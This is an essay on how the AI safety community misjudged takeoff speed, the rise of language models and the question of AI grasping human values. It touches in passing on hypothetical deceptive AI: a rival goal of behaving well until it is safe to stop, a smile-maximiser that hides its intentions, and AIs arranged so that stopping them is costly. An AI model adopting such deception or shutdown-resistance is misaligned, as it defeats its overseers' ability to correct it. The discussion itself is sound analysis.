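# What the AI safety community failed to foresee, and why

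## Who the community was, what it expected, and how to judge a miss

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and organisations that has worked since about 2000 on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its main technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In its early years the community consisted of a few mailing lists and blogs, but by the 2020s people from it were running AI companies and advising governments.

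Members wrote at length about how such AI would arrive, and much of that writing is dated and still online. Seven later developments either contradicted what many members had expected or were ones they had not planned for. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, became the route to general AI, and they gained a working grasp of human values as they developed. Many forecasts were wrong about the pace of progress. Companies released their systems to the public instead of isolating them, and founders who had cited safety as their motive ended up racing one another. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the public became concerned, and governments took up the subject and then partly reversed course.

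### People and institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then quickly leave human intelligence behind.

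Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky until Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that became the community's main meeting place. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, came to the subject through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to transform human life through technology. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called the movement "fractious" and "quasi-utopian". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership.

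Paul Christiano belongs to a younger group. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and then, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, started the Alignment Research Center in 2021. He became one of Yudkowsky's main opponents in the debate over how abruptly AI would arrive, which the blogger Scott Alexander covered in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money or careers. Its largest funder in this field, Open Philanthropy, began making grants on AI risk in 2015 under Holden Karnofsky. He had first heard MIRI's case in 2007 and had remained unconvinced for years.

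### The picture from about 2000 to 2015

The best-known texts of the period describe roughly the same scenario. A small team designs an agent, a system that acts on the world in pursuit of goals. The agent becomes good enough at programming to improve itself, and within days or months it goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The community called this jump a fast takeoff, or "foom". The public and governments notice too late to do much about it.

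From early on, Yudkowsky treated making an AI benevolent as a design problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would achieve it. In late 2008 he and Hanson argued about the whole scenario in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Near the end, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He held that intelligence was "mostly about architecture", and that architecture was mostly about deep insights. He also held that a well-designed mind would need so little data that it could start with a small pool of programmer-teachers and get a large pool of electronic data later.

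At a live debate in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, he said the team would look much like the small groups then trying to build general AI. It would find some new deep insights, combine them with published ones, "go down into their basement" for a while, and come out with an AI able to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed.

He worried that the default team would have only shallow insights. Its AI would improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift with each change until it could guarantee its own modifications, when those values would become permanent. The remedy was a "Friendly" AI, with goals that would survive a billion self-modifications. One reason to keep the group small, according to Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with MIRI, was that such a team could stop and abandon a design that it could not show to be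 safe. Wei Dai quoted him in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. Politics was a much lower priority. In a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) judged it "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.

Bostrom wrote the argument for rapid self-improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

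Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it.

Suppose that after the crossover, optimization power equals *cI*, where *I* is the system's own intelligence and *c* is a constant, while recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*. The formula then gives d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*R*)*I*, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 *R*/*c* units of time. Economies also grow exponentially, so this alone is not alarming. The argument works only if the doubling time is very short or recalcitrance falls as the system improves.

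Bostrom thought there were good reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, about ten million times slower than a microprocessor's clock. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post for a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, summarised several more reasons: a single missing insight might arrive when everything else was ready, a project could buy many times more hardware, and an AI could read the whole internet as soon as it became smart enough.

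Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one, over months or years, and a fast one, over minutes, hours or days. His "fast" is narrower than the community's usual use of the word. He thought a slow takeoff was improbable: "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive." Yudkowsky was less committed to a particular duration than his critics sometimes supposed. In 2008 he wrote that his argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years.

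Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one of those two years, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Bostrom's fast scenario was bleaker still, since it could be too late before anyone noticed anything unusual. In his moderate scenario, governments had a role. Intelligence agencies might already be watching the most promising private projects, and the host state could nationalise a project or shut it down. He also imagined laid-off workers staging mass protests as cheap digital minds flooded the labour market. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a critical review that shares the title of Bostrom's book, took him to want heavy regulation of AI development, perhaps with only a small set of government-approved researchers. So the idea that the world would notice too late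 was strong in this literature, but it belonged to the fast scenario.

### Early dissent

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary firm, UberTool. It finds a set of tools that each help to improve the others, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built tools for building better tools and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights on top of a few key ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

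He also estimated that for one AI to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said the whole process would take longer than a week. He expected some years of work before AI reached a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it reached nanotechnology, and more improvement after that.

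Much of the disagreement was about whether AI projects share what they learn. In 2011 Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which exchange genes only among their own members, because each project wrote its own code and borrowed little. Hanson pointed to farming and industry, where neighbours copied the pioneers. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world. Hanson disputed the odds, but he told the audience that "there is a chance he's right" and that somebody ought to be working on it. He did not foresee present-day AI, because the route to machine intelligence that he took most seriously was emulations, which are software copies of individual human brains.

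Some of Bostrom's own readers also doubted that takeoff would be fast. Grace broke his argument into ten steps and wrote that she did not think it held. She used Google to illustrate how far off the crossover might be. If the company made finding things 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, far too little for the improvement to feed on itself. A participant in the same discussion asked why an AI would become intelligent first and then read the internet, when it could have read most of it already on its way up from being a "stupid intelligence".

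In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Brian Tomasik also expected a gradual transition, a "soft takeoff" in which many sectors of society adapt together to incremental developments. He did not rule out a single project going "foom".

### How to judge a miss

A miss is an important development that most of the community neither predicted nor prepared for, though evidence for it was available at the time. Establishing a miss requires finding a dated statement of what somebody expected, comparing it with the outcome, and then finding out who disagreed before the outcome was known. Some cases are easier to establish because the author concedes the point. Yudkowsky, for example, said that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, went further than he had thought the approach would go.

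An essay's date can mislead, and people's memories are even less reliable. Tomasik first wrote his essay in May 2014 but last updated it in January 2019, so his sentence about a soft takeoff is firm evidence only for the later date. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai wrote that MIRI's plan around 2013 was to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself, which he had argued against since 2004. One commenter who had spent years around MIRI's researchers instead remembered a plan to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. Others produced texts and a video that supported Dai. Dai remarked in a footnote that what had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took hard-to-find evidence to establish.

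Judging a miss also depends on what the text predicted. Bostrom's takeoff starts only when a machine roughly matches a human adult in general ability, and he said one could expect a long wait before that point and a very rapid ascent after it. Years of gradual, public progress below that level therefore do not refute him, though they do count against the idea of a small team working secretly in a basement. It would also be unfair to score a scenario that somebody raised as worth guarding against as if it were a forecast.

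Hindsight bias also makes an outcome seem more foreseeable after it has happened than it was before. The 2014 remark about an AI that reads the internet as it becomes more capable looks prophetic now that we have language models. But in the same thread, another participant imagined a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin powerful firms, and a military AI with a bomb on a tripwire. A reader in 2014 had no obvious way to tell which of these ideas to pursue. The remark shows that somebody had the thought, but it is much weaker evidence that everybody should have acted on it. The choice of cases introduces a similar bias, because a list of misses leaves out whatever the community got right and so cannot measure its overall record.

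Once we have established a miss, we can look for its cause. We distinguish four causes because each tends to leave different evidence.

| Cause | What happened | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody in the community had described the possibility | No earlier statement |
| Discounting | Someone described it, but others gave it little weight or did not act on it | An earlier statement with little uptake |
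| Taboo | A norm inside the community discouraged raising the subject, whoever raised it | An explicit norm, or a view that its holder disclosed only later |
| Reputational pressure | People stayed silent or softened a view because stating it would cost them standing, funding or access | Private and public statements that differ |

Ignorance is the easiest of these to allege but the hardest to prove, because the proof consists of not finding something. Lukas Gloor wrote in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* that, to his knowledge, nobody had highlighted the gradual commercial release of AI tools. A reader then pointed to a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy on the financial incentives for it, so discounting is the better diagnosis. Discounting is not always a mistake, since people have to ignore most ideas, and Hanson gave the foom scenario a low probability while supporting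 work on it. The test is whether anyone answered the early statement, funded work on it or changed a plan because of it.

When someone voices a view only years later, either taboo or reputational pressure could explain the earlier silence. An open prohibition shows that the cause was taboo. In 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post about a future AI that punishes people who had not helped to create it, and then banned the topic from the forum. The useful evidence for reputational pressure is private writing from the time, such as the emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A person's later claim to have held the view all along is weaker evidence, because hindsight bias also distorts people's memories of their own opinions.

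According to a commenter on Dai's post, MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years. If so, a gap in its publications from that period may mean either that its researchers had not thought of something or that they had not published it.

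## Language models as the route to general AI

The best-known early writers on AI risk expected general AI, meaning a system that can handle nearly any intellectual task a person can, to follow from a discovery about how intelligence works. Companies instead made their largest advances towards it by training neural networks to predict the next word of a text, and then training bigger ones in much the same way. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally capable when given much more data and computing power. A handful of people believed this before 2020, but most of the AI safety community did not, for reasons that were better than they now seem.

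### Why text looked like a side road

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human brain is the main support for Yudkowsky's early view that intelligence depends on deep insights. He reasons that because the human genome is rather small, the learning algorithm it specifies has to be fairly simple. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet the same human design, unmodified, produced farming, science, computers and rockets. If a compact design can do all that, there is a compact idea to find, and adding hardware to a program that lacks it looks like wasted effort.

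Experience also gave little reason to expect that scaling would work. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who follows AI research closely, recalled in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that when he first took an interest in AI, in 2004, the advocates of scaling seemed to him to be doing numerology. At the time, no general algorithm improved simply from being run on a larger computer. He names the roboticist Hans Moravec as one of the few who had thought otherwise. Decades earlier, Moravec had extrapolated the price of computing and concluded that hardware would become cheap enough for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s.

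By the mid-2010s neural networks did work, but the most impressive ones played games. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, in 2018 and 2019. He recounts in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that the leading work on general AI then used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. AlphaGo and its successors outplayed the best humans at Go this way, as did similar systems at the video games StarCraft and Dota. These systems resembled the agents in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios more than a program that completed sentences did, because they pursued victory against an opponent who was trying to stop them.

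Even researchers who believed in large networks often expected to need many separate inventions. Gwern attributed a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. On his reading, its researchers expected to build a mind one module at a time, much as if they were copying a mammal's brain. They thought more computing power would improve each module, but that someone would first have to find the right algorithm for it.

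Text prediction raised more specific doubts, several of which Gwern had shared. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. A network might keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase without ever learning logic. Abstraction might require a different architecture, or more computing power than anyone could ever afford. Only expensive experiments could settle these questions, and the sceptical answers were reasonable until somebody ran them.

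### From the next word to general skills

A language model starts out as a network with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described the first stage of its training, called pre-training. The network receives the opening words of a passage and predicts the next one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. It repeats this on an enormous quantity of text. A second stage, post-training, then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

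The size of an error, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 256 gives 8 bits. Gwern gave rough figures for the average error per character over the course of training.

| Error, bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all characters are equally likely |
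| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to turn up near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Human performance on the same task |

The early gains are large and shallow. Below about 2 bits, spelling and word association have little left to give, and most of the remaining errors come from places where the right word depends on a fact or an inference. One of Gwern's examples is a model that predicts that ice cream in a freezer will melt. It can be made into a fuller test:

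*Ann put the soup on the stove and the ice cream in the freezer. An hour later the soup was boiling and the ice cream was …*

The words "ice cream" and "heat" often appear near "melted", so a model that works by association might give "melted" a probability of 60% and "frozen" only 20%. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) If the next word is "frozen", the model's error is 2.3 bits. A model that keeps track of which item went where, and represents what a freezer does, might give "frozen" 90%, for an error of only 0.15 bits. If a case like this comes up once in 10,000 characters, the average error falls by about 0.0002 bits per character. Almost nobody would notice such a small improvement, though it reflects knowledge about the physical world.

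Training does not aim at that knowledge directly. After the wrong guess, many different changes to the weights would make "frozen" more likely. The model could memorise the passage, which helps with no other text, or it could come to represent the fact that freezers make things cold, which also helps with text about frozen peas, ice cubes and burst pipes. Gwern used arithmetic to explain why a model might do one or the other. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it needs for a procedure for addition, so memorising is easier when there is little data. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough data and training, the smallest thing that predicts the sums well is a procedure for addition.

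The same pressure can produce the ability to pick up a new task on the spot. Web text contains phrase lists in two languages, quizzes with their answers, and tables whose columns are related. A model predicts such pages better if it works out from the first few lines what the task is. Dario Amodei, who led much of this work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, described an early case he had seen in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The model received a list of house prices and floor areas. Although it had never seen that exact problem, it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, but not very well.

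According to Amodei, the breadth of the training data mattered as well as its quantity. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, learned from about a billion words of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds of text. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit.

This explanation is easier to accept now than it was in advance. Gwern called the argument for pre-training "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. Theorists already knew of algorithms that would solve any problem in principle, given a computer larger than the universe, and he saw no proof that text prediction was different. When he wrote, researchers still disagreed about why large networks generalise at all. He knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that these abilities would appear at the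 size where they did.

### The signals, and who read them early

Paul Christiano was one of the first people in the community to plan for general AI arriving without a great discovery. Around 2016 he began to write about "prosaic AGI", general AI built in a way that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research by a writer who joined OpenAI in 2021, credits his posts with much of the change in the community's outlook. Christiano disagreed both with people who thought that no useful safety work was possible until researchers knew what powerful AI would look like and with people who thought that prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align. He was arguing about what to prepare for and did not single out text prediction, so somebody could accept his whole argument and still expect the first general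 AI to come from game-playing agents.

Amodei's claim was stronger, but he kept it inside a small circle. He told Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which said that clever new methods mattered very little. He recalled listing seven things that did matter:

- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
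- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two items about keeping the calculations numerically stable.

The document covered robotics and games as well as language. *What just happened?* dates it to around 2018 and notes that Amodei never released it, so the account of its contents relies on his memory, years after the approach had succeeded. When he saw the first scaling results in 2019, he thought the idea had about a 50% chance of being right, far more than he thought anyone else would have given it.

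In 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that can absorb more computing power beat, in the long run, methods into which people have built their own knowledge. Amodei considers this basically the same as his own hypothesis. Many people later treated the essay as the founding text of large language models, but as a post on youngju.dev (2026) points out, Sutton named two general methods, learning and search, and language models had scaled mainly the first. Sutton doubts that language models are the right path. As Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrased the objection, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet. The essay was therefore an early argument for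 scale, but it is weak evidence that anybody foresaw language models in particular.

GPT-2 appeared in 2019. It could write coherent passages and make a fair attempt at summarising a text without being trained for the task. Few people drew large conclusions from this. Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, argued in a talk to colleagues that year that general AI might be about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's. *What just happened?* recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic, apart from co-founder Shane Legg.

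OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, turned the hunch into a measurement. They trained models of many sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size grew. For computing power, the version that Gwern used is

*L* = 2.57 / *C*^0.048

where *L* is the average error and *C* is the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days (a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day). The error here is per token, a word or piece of a word, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table above. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much would give 1.24.

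The exponent is very small. Ten times the computing power reduces the error by only about a tenth, and halving the error takes 2^(1/0.048), or nearly two million, times as much computing power. Ord, who rounds this to a million, told 80,000 Hours that he would have thought it a "pretty bad" scaling relationship. It was still useful to OpenAI because the curve held over many orders of magnitude, so the company could plan its spending around it. The curve did not show which abilities would come with each drop in error.

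GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 117 times as many as GPT-2. After a few examples in its prompt, it could do some arithmetic, translate into English and unscramble anagrams, though OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks. Training it took only about twice the computing power estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which played one board game. Gwern had expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters, and he wrote that he had been wrong about scaling and its advocates had been right. He also complained that researchers had shown "remarkably little interest" in the model, and he thought it unlikely to set off an arms race. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to a passage where he had asked whether GPT-3 would lead to a race for far larger models.

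These dates make the failure smaller than it may seem. Before 2019 there was an argument for scaling but hardly any evidence from language. Between January and May 2020 the evidence became strong, and it was public. Several of its earliest readers worked on safety, some of them at the company that produced it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group at OpenAI was among the first to recognise the scaling laws, and he was by then leading the work on GPT-3. People outside the company could not assess a document they had never seen, but they did have Christiano's posts and, from 2020, Gwern's essay.

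### How Yudkowsky and Ord changed their accounts

Yudkowsky was still unimpressed with GPT-3 more than a year after its release. In a written debate with Christiano and Cotra in September 2021, he said it had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". Christiano agreed that GPT-3 was "still really dumb", but he thought that deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, already looked like a typical industry, growing fast along increasingly predictable lines, with fewer big surprises each year. Yudkowsky replied that he "sure wasn't imagining there was a roadmap to AGI".

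Two years later he conceded part of the point. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, he recalled telling people that stacking more layers of transformers, the design behind the GPT models, would not lead all the way to general AI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected "this paradigm" to lead, and guessed that he had been wrong about what adding layers would do. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He had expected a series of separate discoveries, the last of which would produce something clearly general. Instead, OpenAI had taken what he guessed was much the same design as GPT-3, given it perhaps twenty times the computing power, and produced a system close to general AI.

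People on LessWrong then argued over what Yudkowsky had been wrong about. Some took his admission as proof that he and his colleagues had dismissed neural networks altogether. Gwern remembered that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks might work some day, and would be unsafe if they did, but had doubted that the current wave would get from games to general intelligence. Gwern's version fits the podcast better. Gwern attributed his own better guess to reading the technical papers more closely and keeping a list of cases where scale had helped. By his account, the evidence was available to anyone who followed the research, and MIRI's theorists had their own reasons to look elsewhere.

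Ord's book had also concentrated on the older threat scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In *The Precipice Revisited* he wrote that this scenario "doesn't directly apply" to language models, because they are not inherently agents. People could build agents out of them but did not have to, so a company might first use a non-agent system for safety work, or governments might ban advanced agents and still allow other systems. He also saw a benefit in the models' training on so much text about human values, though this training does not ensure that they act on those values.

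Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass straight through the human range, since he saw nothing special about that range for a machine. Ord replied that it is special for a language model, because people wrote the training text. He thought imitation would bring the models up to human level quickly, but that they might then level off unless somebody found a new approach.

When he spoke to 80,000 Hours a year later, Ord judged language models to be thousands of times more general than AlphaZero, whose makers had been excited that it could play three board games. He called this turn of events a gift. Language models had been the easiest thing to build, and nobody had chosen them for their safety. He thought such accidents had affected humanity's safety more than any deliberate steering had. But he could not say whether the risk from AI had gone up or down since his book, because the race between companies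 had added to it.

Some of what Ord described has since changed back. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training. GPT-4.5 increased it another tenfold, and OpenAI then quietly retired the model. Companies turned to giving pre-trained models large amounts of reinforcement learning, the method behind the game-playing systems. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that results on mathematics contests and many other tasks rose steadily with the amount of this training, just as they had with pre-training. Models now routinely work as agents, so the comfort Ord took from their not being agents did not last long. His point about where their knowledge comes from still applies.

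### Byrnes's defence of the older picture

Byrnes thinks the community has given up on the early scenario too soon. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance now assume a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He instead believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that companies compensate with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. Once somebody finds the core, he expects something close to Yudkowsky's brain in a box in a basement.

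Byrnes bases this view on how the two kinds of system learn. A language model acquires human-level skills quickly by imitating human text, but is then limited by existing human knowledge. A brain-like system has to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do that. Reaching human level this way is hard, but he thinks a system that can do it can also surpass human level with little extra work.

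Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take about a thousandth of the computing power used for the language models of 2022, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. In Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be fast even if neither humans nor machines put in more effort than before. Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, relied on an AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks the new methods are "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

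A commenter on the post accepts that a new kind of AI may come but disputes that it would come suddenly. The commenter argues that someone will first build an inefficient version and run it on a large cluster, probably combined with language models. The commenter expects a much bigger system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a superintelligence fits on a gaming card. Language models took many years of work even though their core is also simple enough to fit in a 30-page guide. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best. Gradual progress seems more likely, since most technologies work badly before they work well, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the profits are large.

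In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimated when the next major advance might come using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting *t* more. Transformers were nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. The rule is crude, but it shows that needing a new method does not imply a long delay. Byrnes agrees on this point, and wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that 10 or 20 years was more than enough time for techniques that did not yet exist.

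Byrnes predicted in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like code editors and search engines. That prediction already looks wrong, though events up to December 2026 test it only partially. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, though he called this a weak measure. By the end of the year, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research.

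AI has gone beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics too. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. It had gone unproven since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, a proof was found with AI. His general point still holds, since the problem stayed open for more than 160 years, but it is now harder to assume that existing AI will contribute no more than a software library does to finding the next kind of AI.

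In mid-2026, after language models had produced new results on open problems, Byrnes argued that mathematicians could absorb such results quickly using concepts they already had. By contrast, AlphaZero had surpassed centuries of accumulated human play in about three days, and no language model had built a comparable body of new knowledge. He also withdrew the word "plateau", and now says that the models may keep improving at many things while remaining bad at a few that matter. His clearest example is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, which no AI system is publicly known to have done. Amodei grants that it is a real puzzle why a model needs so much more text than a person does, but he doubts that it matters.

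If Byrnes is right, the early writers described the second arrival of powerful AI but missed the first, which drew in the companies, the money and the public. Evidence for his view will be hard to find in advance, because he expects the new methods to look like a niche research topic, with no obvious relevance to general AI, until at most two years before superintelligence.

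## Models that understand human values

GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of writing about what people value, and by 2023 it could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. Some readers of the early literature took this as proof that its writers had been wrong about alignment. Whether they were wrong depends on which of several claims they were making.

### The worry about wishes

Yudkowsky gave the worry its best-known form in a 2007 essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In his example, your mother is inside a burning building, and you own a machine that grants wishes exactly as you word them. You wish for her to be far from the centre of the building, and the machine blows the building up, throwing her body a long way. You also wanted her to be alive and unburned, and you wanted many other things that you did not think to mention. Yudkowsky argued that the full list is finite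 but long, and that no single goal, such as happiness, can replace it.

Leaving something people value out of a machine's objective does the most harm when the machine is capable. Suppose a rescue robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed, *x*, and care, *y*. The family values the product *xy*, because a rescue is worthless to them if it is so careless that it kills or so slow that it never arrives. But the programmers have told the robot to maximise *x* alone. A weak robot that raises *x* from 1 to 5 also raises the family's score from 9 to 25. A stronger robot raises *x* to 10, which doubles its own score but leaves no effort for care, so the family's score falls to zero.

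Arguments about this worry tend to mix up three claims:

- The machine will not know what people value.
- The machine may know, but its builders cannot point it at what it knows, meaning that they cannot make that knowledge its goal.
- The machine will not care. Whatever it knows, and whatever its builders aimed at, something else will motivate it.

A company can have the same problems with a new employee. The employee may not know the company's policies, the manager may be unable to put them into words, or the employee may have read them but ignore them.

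### Barnett's argument and MIRI's reply

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who had joined the alignment discussions on LessWrong in 2019, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should make MIRI's writers more optimistic. He disputed part of the claim about pointing, and said several times that he was not accusing them of thinking that AI would fail to understand people. MIRI had described a problem of "value identification", which he took to mean producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understands human values does not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent.

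Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing a function that captures human values. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions in plain text that anyone could check, and it generally did what users meant, even when their literal words meant something else. Later models could judge pictures and other kinds of input in the same way. Barnett granted that none of this made an AI care about the answers. But he thought MIRI had expected both obtaining the function and getting an AI to maximise it to be hard, and that the first had turned out easier than MIRI had said.

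Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, while getting it into the AI's predictions was straightforward in theory. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because it meant that so much had to be put into the preferences. He compared improving prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which is easy but doesn't solve the main problem.

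Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, asked what anyone gained by consulting an AI about human values when an AI could already consult a human. Another participant observed that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction. Barnett's defenders reasonably replied that a person on the phone lacks the context and is slower and less capable than the AI they would be advising, whereas engineers can build a language model into the system, where it shares the system's knowledge.

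A more technical objection concerned how training selects a goal. If several goals would produce equally good behaviour during training, the process may favour whichever takes the fewest bits to specify, given what the model already knows, with each extra bit halving the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values take 40 bits to specify in a weak model, while a rival goal, such as behaving well only until it is safe to stop, takes 30. Training is then 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely to select the rival. A model that understands the world better might need only 20 bits for human values and 10 for the rival. Both goals would be much easier to specify, but the odds would be the same. GPT-4 is good evidence that human values now take fewer bits to specify, but it is little evidence about how many more they take than a rival goal.

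### What the older texts say

MIRI's writers did say before GPT-4 that understanding human values would not be enough to make a machine act on them. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, compared such a machine to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. It concluded that a system would have to be "deliberately constructed to pursue" the right goals.

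In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the goal of producing smiles. At first it makes people happy. As it becomes more capable, it proposes injecting them with heroin, and when the programmers forbid drugs, it turns to altering brains. By then it can predict that the programmers would object, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. A model that understands people would not refute the talk, because the imagined AI already converses in English and knows what people want.

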